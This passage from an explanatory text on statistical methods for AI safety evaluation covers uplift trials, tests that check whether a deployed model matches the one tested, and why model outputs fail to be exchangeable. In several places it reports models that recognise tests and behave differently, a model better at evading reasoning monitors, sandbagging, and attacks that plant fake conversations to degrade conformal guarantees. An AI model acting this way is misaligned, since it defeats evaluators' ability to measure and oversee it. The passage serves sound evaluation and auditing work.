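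Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. An independent statistician assigned the groups using public random numbers drawn at times registered beforehand, so anyone could check the assignment. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

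Only nine people completed the three core tasks, 4 of the 77 with AI and 5 of the 76 without. The randomization test uses the same calculation as for Fisher's tea-tasting colleague. If access to AI made no difference to anyone, the same nine people would have succeeded whichever group they were in. A random draw of 77 people from the 153 includes at least four of those nine 75.9% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.759. With nine successes, the result would have been significant only if at least eight had been in the AI group.

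A finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't show that the AI is safe, because the null hypothesis was that AI doesn't help, and the trial only failed to reject it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

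Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The gap was larger among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025), but random assignment protects that comparison less, because access to AI could have affected who kept attending. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the steps are not independent and the 21 can't count as separate successes in a sign-flip test.

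### Testing against a stated margin

To show that uplift is small, an evaluator must choose a margin in advance and reject the hypothesis that uplift is at least that large, as in an equivalence test. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an improvement and stated no margin. They also note that experts disagree about how much novice uplift would matter.

AI access can't raise the success rate by more than the success rate with AI, so when success is rare, an exact upper bound on that rate is a simple way to bound the increase. Four successes among the 77 people in the AI group give an upper bound of 11.5% by Clopper and Pearson's method. If the participants were a random sample of novices, the trial would therefore have ruled out an increase of 12 percentage points, had that been the registered margin. Even if nobody in the AI group had succeeded, the bound would have been 3.8%,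 so this method couldn't have ruled out an increase smaller than that.

A comparison with the control group can do better but needs many people. If the true success rate is 6% in both groups, an evaluator needs about 280 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of five percentage points, and about 1,740 per group for two points, by the usual large-sample formula. The evaluator could also express the margin as a ratio, which may matter more than a difference in percentage points if many people are going to try. The trial's data are compatible with a doubling of the success rate.

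Graded scores allow an exact randomization test against a margin. Suppose the margin is ten points out of 100, and participants with AI average 52 while those without average 50. The evaluator subtracts ten from every score in the AI group, which lowers its average to 42, and then reshuffles the group labels. If the AI group's adjusted average is lower than in all but 5% of the reshuffles, she can reject the hypothesis that AI access gave everyone at least ten points. She can't rule out that it gave a few people far more than ten, who may be the ones a biosecurity expert worries about.

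### The most a model can be brought to do

A capability threshold usually concerns what a model could do for skilled users, but a trial or benchmark measures what it did with particular prompts, tools and users. No sample can put an upper limit on what the model could do, since an untried prompt may work much better than all those tested.

A model that passed the 299-prompt test could still be of considerable use to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt to get dangerous help succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

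An uplift trial measures a model's ability together with the participants' skill at using it, as METR (2026), an evaluation nonprofit, points out. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them identify what was going wrong. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial's organizers warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

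The upper bound on uplift from the 2025 models is also weak evidence about uplift from newer ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) reports on the participants' conversations with the models. The 2025 models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and models from 2026 were more accurate.

An evaluator can at least measure how well her methods bring out an ability. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a team of experts succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against such models and appears to succeed in 10% of campaigns against models without the ability. One failed campaign against a new model then divides the odds that it has the ability by nine. If the false success rate were 85% instead, the failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Both figures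 assume that the new model responds to the experts as the reference models did, which a sandbagging model would not do.

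## Can a test show that the model tested is the model deployed?

A safety result describes the system the evaluators tested. Customers usually reach a model through an API, which takes a prompt and returns a response without showing what produced it. The provider may have quantized the model (stored its weights less precisely to save money), trained it further, added hidden instructions or sent some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that such changes can affect safety, for example when a hidden prompt makes the model easier to misuse.

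Permutation tests suit this question because the auditor can send the same prompts to both systems as often as she likes. If the systems are identical and each response is an independent draw, swapping the labels "tested" and "deployed" doesn't change the joint distribution of the responses. The test also uses the tested model itself as the reference, rather than older honest models, which were a poor reference for a new one.

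She does need access to that reference. If the weights are public, she can run the model herself. If they aren't, she can compare a reseller's responses with those from the developer's own API, or today's responses with those she saved during the safety evaluation.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is large when responses from the same system resemble one another more than they resemble the other system's responses. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two systems' response distributions for a prompt, and let $k(y,y')$ measure the similarity of two responses. Then

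$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The tested model answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the deployed model gives each answer half the time. Let $k$ be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the tested model match 58% of the time, two from the deployed model match 50% of the time, and one from each model match 50% of the time. The MMD is therefore $0.58 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.08$. It would be zero if the models were identical. The auditor estimates the MMD from her samples, averages it over prompts, and gets a p-value by shuffling the labels that mark which model gave each answer.

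Long responses almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses have the same token. The resulting MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens combine. If one model answers "yes, safe" and "no, dangerous" equally often, and another answers "yes, dangerous" and "no, safe" equally often, the MMD between them is zero.

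The test still works well on many real changes. With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, it had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of code more than half the time, even though the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles. An auditor might therefore detect harmful fine-tuning without asking harmful questions.

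Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (services offering a particular model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 as differing from the original models. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

### When only some requests go to a substitute

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the MMD test's power against 8-bit versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than rejecting at random. Gao and colleagues had reported good power against 8-bit versions, so the result seems to depend on the model and the set-up. The test did better on 70-billion-parameter models, but its power fell to about 5% when only 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version.

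The formula explains this drop. If a provider sends a share $\rho$ of requests to a substitute with distribution $A$, then $Q = (1-\rho)P + \rho A$, and

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \rho^2\,\text{MMD}(P,A).$$

Rerouting 20% of requests leaves only 4% of the distance. The auditor then needs roughly 25 times as many responses for the same power.

A dishonest provider could also recognize unusual or repeated prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues make this harder by sending each ordinary user prompt only once. The auditor ranks the API's response by score among, say, 100 responses she generates locally for the same prompt. If the systems are identical, every rank is equally likely, as with a conformal p-value, so she checks whether the ranks from many prompts are evenly spread. This test had more power than MMD in all their experiments, which included harmful fine-tuning,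 hidden jailbreak prompts and partial rerouting. It requires a local copy of the model to calculate the scores.

### Shuffling within each prompt

AI agents often return an action, such as a call to a calendar program, with little or no text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tools the two systems choose. Each of its 20 prompt templates lists, in random order, several tools that do the same job, and the auditor runs each template 50 times on each system. The statistic is an MMD like the one in the colour example, with tools in place of colours.

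The test shuffles the system labels only within each template, because choices from different templates are not exchangeable. If the auditor ran more email tasks on one system and more calendar tasks on the other, shuffling all the choices together could produce a significant difference between two identical systems.

Running equal numbers of each task prevents that error, but shuffling everything together would still reduce the test's power. Most shuffles would put more email tasks on one side than the other, and this imbalance, which the real comparison can't have, would create large differences. If the model picked one tool 90% of the time and a second tool 10% of the time in every template, the shuffled values would be about five times as large on average as with shuffling inside templates, so the test would miss many real differences.

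The tool test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarm when the researchers compared each model with itself. The MMD test on text did equally well. The two tests differed when the researchers kept the weights fixed and changed only the system prompt, the instructions a provider places before the user's request. In 15 such comparisons, covering five models and three prompts, the tool test rejected once, the text MMD test ten times and the rank test eight times. The text MMD test rejected on three of the five models even when the system prompt was a single space.

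Wang and colleagues count all these rejections as false positives, which is correct if the question is whether the provider swapped the weights. But the null hypothesis of the text tests is that the responses have the same distribution, and a new system prompt can change that distribution. A safety evaluator may well want to detect such a prompt. The tool test would miss a jailbreak prompt that didn't change the model's choice of tools.

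The tool test is also vulnerable to rerouting. It no longer detected a substitution when GPT-4o-mini handled half of the requests meant for GPT-4o. Evading the test by imitation is harder. A small model trained to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 templates passed on those but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013), so auditors should keep some templates private.

### Does a new prompt change the answers?

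An evaluator can use the same kind of test before deployment to check whether a planned system prompt changes a model's behaviour. Rauba and colleagues compared answers to a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. None of four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, changed GPT-4's answers significantly, but "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" did. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly for three of the four medical roles and for none of the four non-medical ones. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models respond less consistently to instructions.

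The study reports an effect size beside each p-value, which helps separate large changes from small ones. But a non-significant result doesn't show that two systems match. When the study compared other models with GPT-4 using a fixed prompt, only two differed significantly from it, although all were different models.

### Comparing weights

An auditor who has both sets of weights can compare the files to check whether they are identical. She needs a statistical test to check whether one model derives from the other. For example, someone might fine-tune a tested model and release it under a new name.

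In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) answer this with a permutation test on the weights. The hidden units in each layer of a network can be renumbered, along with their connections, without changing the model's outputs. Developers set the initial weights at random, so every numbering is equally likely before training. This remains true after training if training treats all the units alike. The auditor can therefore make exchangeable copies of a model by renumbering its units, without training anything.

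The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. If so, the first model should be no more similar to the second than copies of the first with renumbered units are. But if the second is a fine-tuned version of the first, unit 17 in one will probably still resemble unit 17 in the other. Even in a layer of only five units, the probability that all five would match by chance is 1/120.

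The training procedure $A$ has to satisfy

$$\pi(A(\theta^0)) = A(\pi(\theta^0))$$

for every renumbering $\pi$ of the initial weights $\theta^0$. In other words, renumbering the units and then training must give the same model as training and then renumbering. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common training methods, satisfy this condition because they apply the same rule to every unit. A method that set each unit's learning rate according to its number would not. Nor would dropout, which switches off some units during training, if the list of units to switch off were fixed in advance. An extension of the proof covers dropout that chooses the units at random. Only one of the two models has to meet the condition, so a developer can test a stranger's model without knowing how the stranger trained it.

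The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama-7B architecture. For all 69 related pairs, a test with 99 renumbered copies gave the lowest p-value it could, 0.01, and two faster tests gave p-values that were numerically zero. One related model had trained on another 750 billion tokens after splitting off from Llama 2. Comparing outputs did not reliably distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. The outputs of CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some independently trained models did.

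Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can renumber its units after fine-tuning. The test's false-positive rate stays correct, but the test will probably miss the connection. A second test matches up the two models' units before comparing them, which makes it robust to renumbering. It has no proven false-positive rate, though its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed roughly as valid p-values should be.

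Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, look for a model's ancestors by comparing outputs, so they don't need the weights. They shuffle similarity scores among the candidate ancestors. But their null hypothesis is only that the candidates are equally similar to the model on average, which doesn't make the scores exchangeable, so their guarantee holds only in the limit of many prompts.

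None of these ancestry tests can show that a safety result for the tested model also holds for the deployed one. A test should reject independence for both an exact copy of a safe model and a version fine-tuned to cause harm, because both derive from the safe model.

### Real but harmless differences

Tests for identical outputs have the opposite problem, because two systems are almost never identical. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most probable token, which should make their outputs repeatable. Over 100 prompts, the outputs from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

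With enough queries, a test will detect even a trivial difference. Suppose a rounding difference makes one system begin 51% of its answers with "Sure" and the other 50%. An auditor with 1,000 responses from each has about a 7% chance of rejecting the null at the 5% level. With 39,000 from each, she has an 80% chance. The rejection would be correct, but it would give no reason to doubt the safety result.

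One solution is an equivalence test with a tolerance margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this for audits of companies because the company must then show that any difference is within the margin. More data then helps a good system pass, instead of raising its chance of failing over a trivial difference.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions such a test needs. If two models differ on a share $p_d$ of the questions (one right, the other wrong) and the margin is $m$, Singh's formula is

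$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

On MMLU, quantized models typically differ from the originals on 14% of questions, so the formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of two percentage points. Singh gives the power as 80%, but it is only about 60%, because the observed difference can be too large in either direction even when the true accuracies are equal, and the formula allows for only one direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula corrects this and raises the number of questions to about 3,000.

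A permutation test loses its exact guarantee when a tolerance margin is added. If the null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least two points, their labels are not exchangeable, so Singh uses a bell-curve approximation. Hoeffding's bound would restore an exact guarantee, but the test would then need about 15,000 questions even if the observed difference were zero.

The margin also covers only the quantity the auditor chose. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. Similarly, two models could refuse the same share of harmful requests but comply with different ones. A margin on the MMD would cover more kinds of change, but it is hard to say what distance would be dangerous. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the MMD explained only 39% of the variation in how much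 accuracy differed on a coding benchmark.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of fixing one. Readers can compare that margin with the difference they consider important.

### Allowing for many honest configurations

Another solution is to widen the null hypothesis to include several honest ways of running the model. Gao and colleagues did this with two levels of numerical precision, 32-bit and 16-bit, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both. If a provider honestly uses either one, the null hypothesis for that version is true, so the test against it rejects no more often than its significance level. The two tests can't both reject more often than that one does, so the exact guarantee still holds, but the procedure has less power.

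Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, cover 16 to 19 configurations, with different levels of randomness, system prompts, numerical precisions and penalties for repetition. They score each response by how improbable its tokens are under the claimed model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative log probability of token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that this quantity would have if the claimed model had generated the token. If the settings change but the model doesn't, the scores of all responses tend to shift together. The method therefore adjusts the temperature, which controls randomness, until the scores average about zero, and then counts the responses that score above 3. A substitute model tends to produce a few such outliers even if it handles only some of the requests.

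Mei and colleagues simulate honest audits under each configuration, find the count that only 5% of those audits exceed, and use the highest of these counts as the threshold. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings. When they calibrated the MMD and rank tests on the same configurations, neither had any power against 10% substitution in the experiments with short responses.

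The 5% limit on false alarms holds, up to simulation error, only for the configurations on the list. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When they left the penalty settings off the list, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. A provider with an honest but unusual configuration could therefore be falsely accused more than 5% of the time.

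A wider null also makes a pass less informative. Some endpoints that used 4-bit weights passed the test on short responses, but the safety evaluators may never have tested a 4-bit version. An evaluator who wants to know whether a safety result still applies should include in the null only configurations she has evaluated, even if the test then flags honest providers more often.

Auditors can avoid much of this difficulty if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) describes checks in which the provider and auditor share the random seed used to generate a response, so the auditor can verify that response directly instead of comparing distributions. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that certifies which model is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the number of tokens generated per second by less than 3%. An auditor who relies on this hardware has to trust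 its manufacturer instead of the provider.

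## When are model outputs not exchangeable, and what does that do to a test?

Suppose an evaluator sends one prompt to one model 20 times, with the same settings and in a new conversation each time. The 20 responses are exchangeable because each is an independent draw from the same distribution. If she instead sends the prompt 20 times in a single conversation, each response can depend on the earlier ones, so the responses may no longer be exchangeable.

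*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which discusses psychological research on language models, warns that even separate responses from one model are not like answers from different people. Repeated responses to one prompt support a claim only about that model's answers to that prompt. Safety claims usually cover many questions, later dates or real users, so repeated sampling alone cannot support them. Responses can also depend on one another, conditions can change, the model can react to being tested, and the choice of cases can distort the comparison.

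### Repeated samples of the same question

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model does worse on hazardous questions. She samples 20 responses to each of 25 hazardous questions and 25 control questions, for 500 responses per group. Hazard actually makes no difference, and both groups come from a pool in which the model gets half of the questions right about 85% of the time and the other half about 15% of the time. Two responses to the same question then have a correlation of 0.5, so half of the variance in single responses comes from differences between questions.

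One group may happen to get 15 easy questions and the other ten, which by itself creates a gap of 14 percentage points. For $n$ questions with $T$ responses each, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average score as

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between responses to the same question. Both are 0.125 here, so each group's average has a variance of 0.00525. If the 500 responses were independent, the variance would be only 0.0005. The true figure is 10.5 times as large, and in general the factor is $1 + (T-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

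A test that shuffles single responses misses this. Each shuffled group gets about ten responses to every question, so the two groups look nearly alike. The gap between shuffled groups has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, while the real gap has a standard deviation of 10.2 points. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the gap exceeds about 6.2 points, and chance alone produces a gap that large about 54% of the time. Sampling more responses per question makes the error worse, and with 100 responses to each question the false-positive rate would be about 78%.

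*When LLMs get significantly worse* describes the extreme case, in which a model gives the same answers on every run. Suppose an altered model loses six questions that the original got right and gains four. The one-sided p-value is 0.38. If an evaluator ran the benchmark 20 times and counted every run as new data, she would have 120 losses and 80 gains, and a p-value of about 0.003.

The evaluator can fix this by averaging the responses to each question and then shuffling whole questions, which in the example means shuffling 50 averages between the two groups. If the questions are exchangeable under the null, this test is exact, however correlated the responses to each question are. With paired questions, she would flip the sign of each pair's average difference. The drawback is that the gap now has to reach about 20 points to be significant.

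More samples of the same questions would hardly lower that bar. The gap's standard deviation is 14.1 points with one response per question and 10.2 with 20, and it would be 10.0 with infinitely many. If she spread the same 1,000 responses over 1,000 different questions, it would be 3.2. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise recommend using every available question before taking more samples of any. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan sample sizes based on the number of independent units instead of the number of responses.

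A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents on each question up to 64 times and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests information retrieval. They regard a high correlation as a good sign because it means that an agent performs consistently on the same task, but it also causes a test that shuffles single runs to underestimate the variance. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.77, the true variance is about 50 times what the test assumes. The paper's formula for confidence intervals has the same flaw, since it divides by the total number of runs as if they were independent.

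### Templates and shared environments

Sometimes the evaluator has to shuffle groups of questions instead of single questions. If the 25 hazardous questions come from five templates and the control questions from five others, there may be only ten independent units, and 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five. A better design fills every template with both a hazardous and a harmless subject and swaps the labels within each template. Ten templates then give 1,024 arrangements, and differences in difficulty between templates cancel out.

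AI agents can also affect one another through resources they share. If 20 agents work on one server, an agent that fills the disk or deletes a file can make the other 19 fail. Outside services can also make runs fail together. Mustahsan and colleagues list rate limits and unstable responses among the causes of variation. They also scored any query that took more than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow service could have caused many failures at once.

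Suppose all the hazardous tasks run on one server and all the control tasks on another. There are only two units, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, however many agents take part. The evaluator can avoid this by giving each run a fresh copy of the environment. If the agents have to share an environment, she can randomly choose which ones receive a treatment, such as a note about hazard. The randomization test is then exact even if the agents interfere with one another.

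### Settings that differ from those used in calibration

A provider may change how it runs a model without changing the model's training or the questions users ask. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how this affects conformal methods. They ran eight small language models in 12 settings, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. For each question, a conformal method produced a set of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. The table shows how often the sets contained the correct answer, averaged over the models, with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5 in deployment.

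| Benchmark | Calibrated in the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Leaving the correct answer out of the set is a false positive, because it rejects a true null hypothesis. On MMLU-Pro, the mismatch raised the false-positive rate from about 10% to 36% on average, and to 49% in the worst setting.

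Temperature probably explains most of this. Halving it squares the model's probabilities before rescaling them to add up to one. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 80%, halving the temperature changes these to 5.9% and 94.1%. A rule calibrated at the higher temperature to keep every answer with a probability above 15% would then keep the correct answer at that temperature but drop it at the lower one.

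The table shows an especially bad case, because low deployment temperatures caused the largest losses. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four deployment temperatures, still with 4-bit weights, coverage on MMLU-Pro under mismatched calibration was 84.2%. Their results don't isolate the effect of reduced precision, because nine of the 11 mismatched settings also differ in temperature. Losses also vary greatly between models. On DBpedia-14, with the same averaging, coverage under the worst calibration setting ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another, so an evaluator can't predict a new model's loss from the results for others.

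Noise that is equally likely to help either side of a comparison doesn't invalidate a sign-flip test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports that rerunning an unchanged Llama model changed 6.6% of its scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH, because rounding errors can build up differently from run to run. But the changes were nearly balanced, with 162 answers going from right to wrong and 166 from wrong to right.

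The simplest repair is to recalibrate in the setting the provider will use. If the evaluator doesn't know the setting, she can calibrate separately in each possible one and use the most cautious threshold. Suppose keeping a monitor's false alarms at 5% requires a threshold of 0.70, 0.75 or 0.90, depending on the setting. With a threshold of 0.90, the 5% guarantee holds in all three settings, because raising a threshold can never create a false alarm. The same reasoning justified using the highest threshold in the audits of commercial endpoints.

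In Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments, the worst-case threshold restored coverage to 90% in nearly all cases but made the answer sets larger. With such a threshold, the monitor in the example would miss dishonest transcripts that score between 0.70 and 0.90 in the setting that needed a threshold of only 0.70. The evaluator also needs a calibration set for each setting and has no guarantee for a setting she left out. Pooling the calibration data from all 12 settings is less demanding, but its guarantee holds only on average over the same mixture of settings. In the deployment setting shown in the table, pooling gave 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

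### Updates in the middle of an evaluation

Conditions can also change while the evaluator is collecting data. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. If an evaluator had pooled responses from both variants, the resulting refusal rate would not have been accurate for either one.

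SecureBio knew about the update, but a provider can also change a model without changing its name, so that an evaluator pools responses from two systems without knowing it. Suppose she wants to know whether rewording a request affects refusals, and in fact it doesn't. The model refuses 20% of the time before a silent update and 80% afterwards. She collects 100 responses to each wording, but 70 of the responses to the first wording come before the update, compared with only 30 of the responses to the second. The expected refusal rates are then 38% for the first wording and 62% for the second, and a test that shuffles all 200 responses will give a significant result more than nine times in ten.

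The solution is to shuffle only within blocks, as the tool-choice test did within its templates. Here the blocks are the periods before and after the update, so every shuffled dataset keeps 70 early responses to the first wording and 30 to the second. If the responses within each period are exchangeable under the null, the test is exact.

She doesn't need to know when the update happened. She can send the two wordings one after the other, toss a coin to decide which goes first, and run the test by flipping the sign of each pair's difference. If the wording has no effect, the coin tosses make the test exact under any drift. Shuffling within blocks doesn't help when each block contains only one wording. If she collected every response to the first wording in June and every response to the second in July, shuffling within each month would change nothing, and the p-value would be 1.

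### When the model recognizes the test

Even if every setting matches deployment, a model can recognize that it is being evaluated and behave differently as a result. Its test responses are then not exchangeable with its responses to real users. Evaluation awareness doesn't affect the test if the model's behavior stays the same.

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 2% of real requests. In an evaluation, it recognizes 95% of the prompts as tests and gives no harmful responses to those, so its harm rate there is 0.1%. An evaluator runs the 299-prompt test for a harm rate below 1%. Without evaluation awareness, the model would pass 0.2% of the time. With it, the model passes 74% of the time, although the nominal limit on false certificates is 5%. A larger test would find some harmful responses, but even 299,000 prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate in the evaluation,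 not the 2% rate on real requests.

Recent models show clear signs of awareness that they are being tested, but the published rates are hard to interpret. According to Forkast, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may just have mentioned them less often. Researchers at OpenAI warn that a model's reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in its written chain of thought.

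According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If an evaluator discards the runs in which such a model mentions a test, the remaining runs may therefore include many in which it recognized the test without saying so. OpenAI made a similar point in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautioning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

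To make tests less recognizable, evaluators need to know how models recognize them. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons they gave. In models with about 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and the models more often recalled known benchmarks or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. These explanations may not reflect how the models decided, but a separate analysis of which words influenced the classification was consistent with them.

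Rewriting 200 prompts that the models had classified as tests changed the classification for 48% of them on average. Also adjusting the models' internal activations raised this to about 71%. The models still classified the rest as tests, and adjusting their activations creates another difference from deployment. OpenAI's simulated conversations avoid much of this problem, since GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests about as often as it did real ones. Williams and colleagues found that models also reasoned about oversight about as often in simulation as in deployment. These similar rates make similar behaviour more plausible, but a model could still label the same share of simulated and real conversations as tests for different reasons and act differently in them.

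### Pressure from other text in the prompt

Models also react to other models' answers. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions that each had answered alone, aiming for answer sets that contain the correct answer 90% of the time. They then put the same questions after an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell to 74%. Coverage rose to about 94% when the invented models disagreed or all gave the correct answer.

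The loss equals the share of correct answers that the pressure removes from the sets, minus the share it adds. In one run, it removed 19.8% and added 3.2%, for a net loss of 16.6 points. A model's confidence when it answers alone doesn't predict its loss. Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model tested, and its coverage fell to 63%, while the less confident Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90% when calibrated separately.

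An attacker can do much more damage on selected questions than average coverage shows. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and applied pressure only to the 10% of questions on which it was least confident, which can be chosen without knowing the answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, a drop that an operator could easily overlook. Combining the models gave little protection because all four read the same false conversation and shifted together.

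These losses matter if, for example, the system acts alone when the answer set contains one answer and consults a person when it contains several. The set contained only the wrong answer for 12% of the questions on which pressure changed the combined system's first choice from right to wrong. The figure for Qwen2.5-32B alone was 71%.

Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90%. But the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% with no pressure and the original calibration. This fix also requires the operator to know what kind of pressure to expect, but the attacker can choose it after calibration.

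### Cases chosen by their results

The calibration set can produce the wrong cut-off even if the model and its settings stay the same. Suppose reviewers collect honest transcripts to calibrate a monitor and drop the 10% that look most suspicious, because they can't be sure those are honest. The evaluator then sets the cut-off so that the monitor flags 5% of the rest. New honest transcripts aren't filtered this way, so the monitor will flag the 10% that the reviewers would have dropped and 5% of the remaining 90%, for a false-alarm rate of 14.5%.

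Choosing difficult cases has the opposite effect. If she calibrates only on the more suspicious-looking half of the honest transcripts, the monitor will flag 2.5% of all honest transcripts and miss more dishonest ones than if she had used both halves.

Selection does more harm when its rule follows the score more closely. Hu and Su ranked questions by the probability that their combined system gave to the *correct* answer. For the lowest tenth, the answer sets contained the correct answer only 13% of the time, even without peer pressure. Such low coverage is almost guaranteed by definition, because the method leaves out correct answers with low probabilities. They also ranked questions by how confident the system was in general. This rule also picks "difficult" questions, but it doesn't use the correct answer, and coverage in the lowest tenth was 92.2%.

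When evaluators of agents drop runs that crashed or never got started, they are often selecting by outcome. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports how much scores vary between runs, once for all runs and once for runs that cleared an initial hurdle, because restricting the runs can bias the estimate. Dropping runs can also bias a comparison between two groups, just as excluding refusals can.

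The best repair is a random sample of cases with no exclusions. If exclusions are unavoidable, the evaluator should choose the rule before she sees any scores and apply it to both calibration and deployment cases. Her guarantee then covers only the cases that pass the rule. In the first example, she could state a 5% false-alarm rate for clear transcripts but no rate for ambiguous ones, which are probably the ones she most wants to check.

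### Reweighting the calibration cases

Sometimes the same kinds of case appear in calibration and deployment, but in different proportions. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for this with weighted conformal prediction. Each case gets a weight $w$, the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in calibration. The p-value adds up weights instead of counting cases:

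$$p = \frac{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}} w_i}{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

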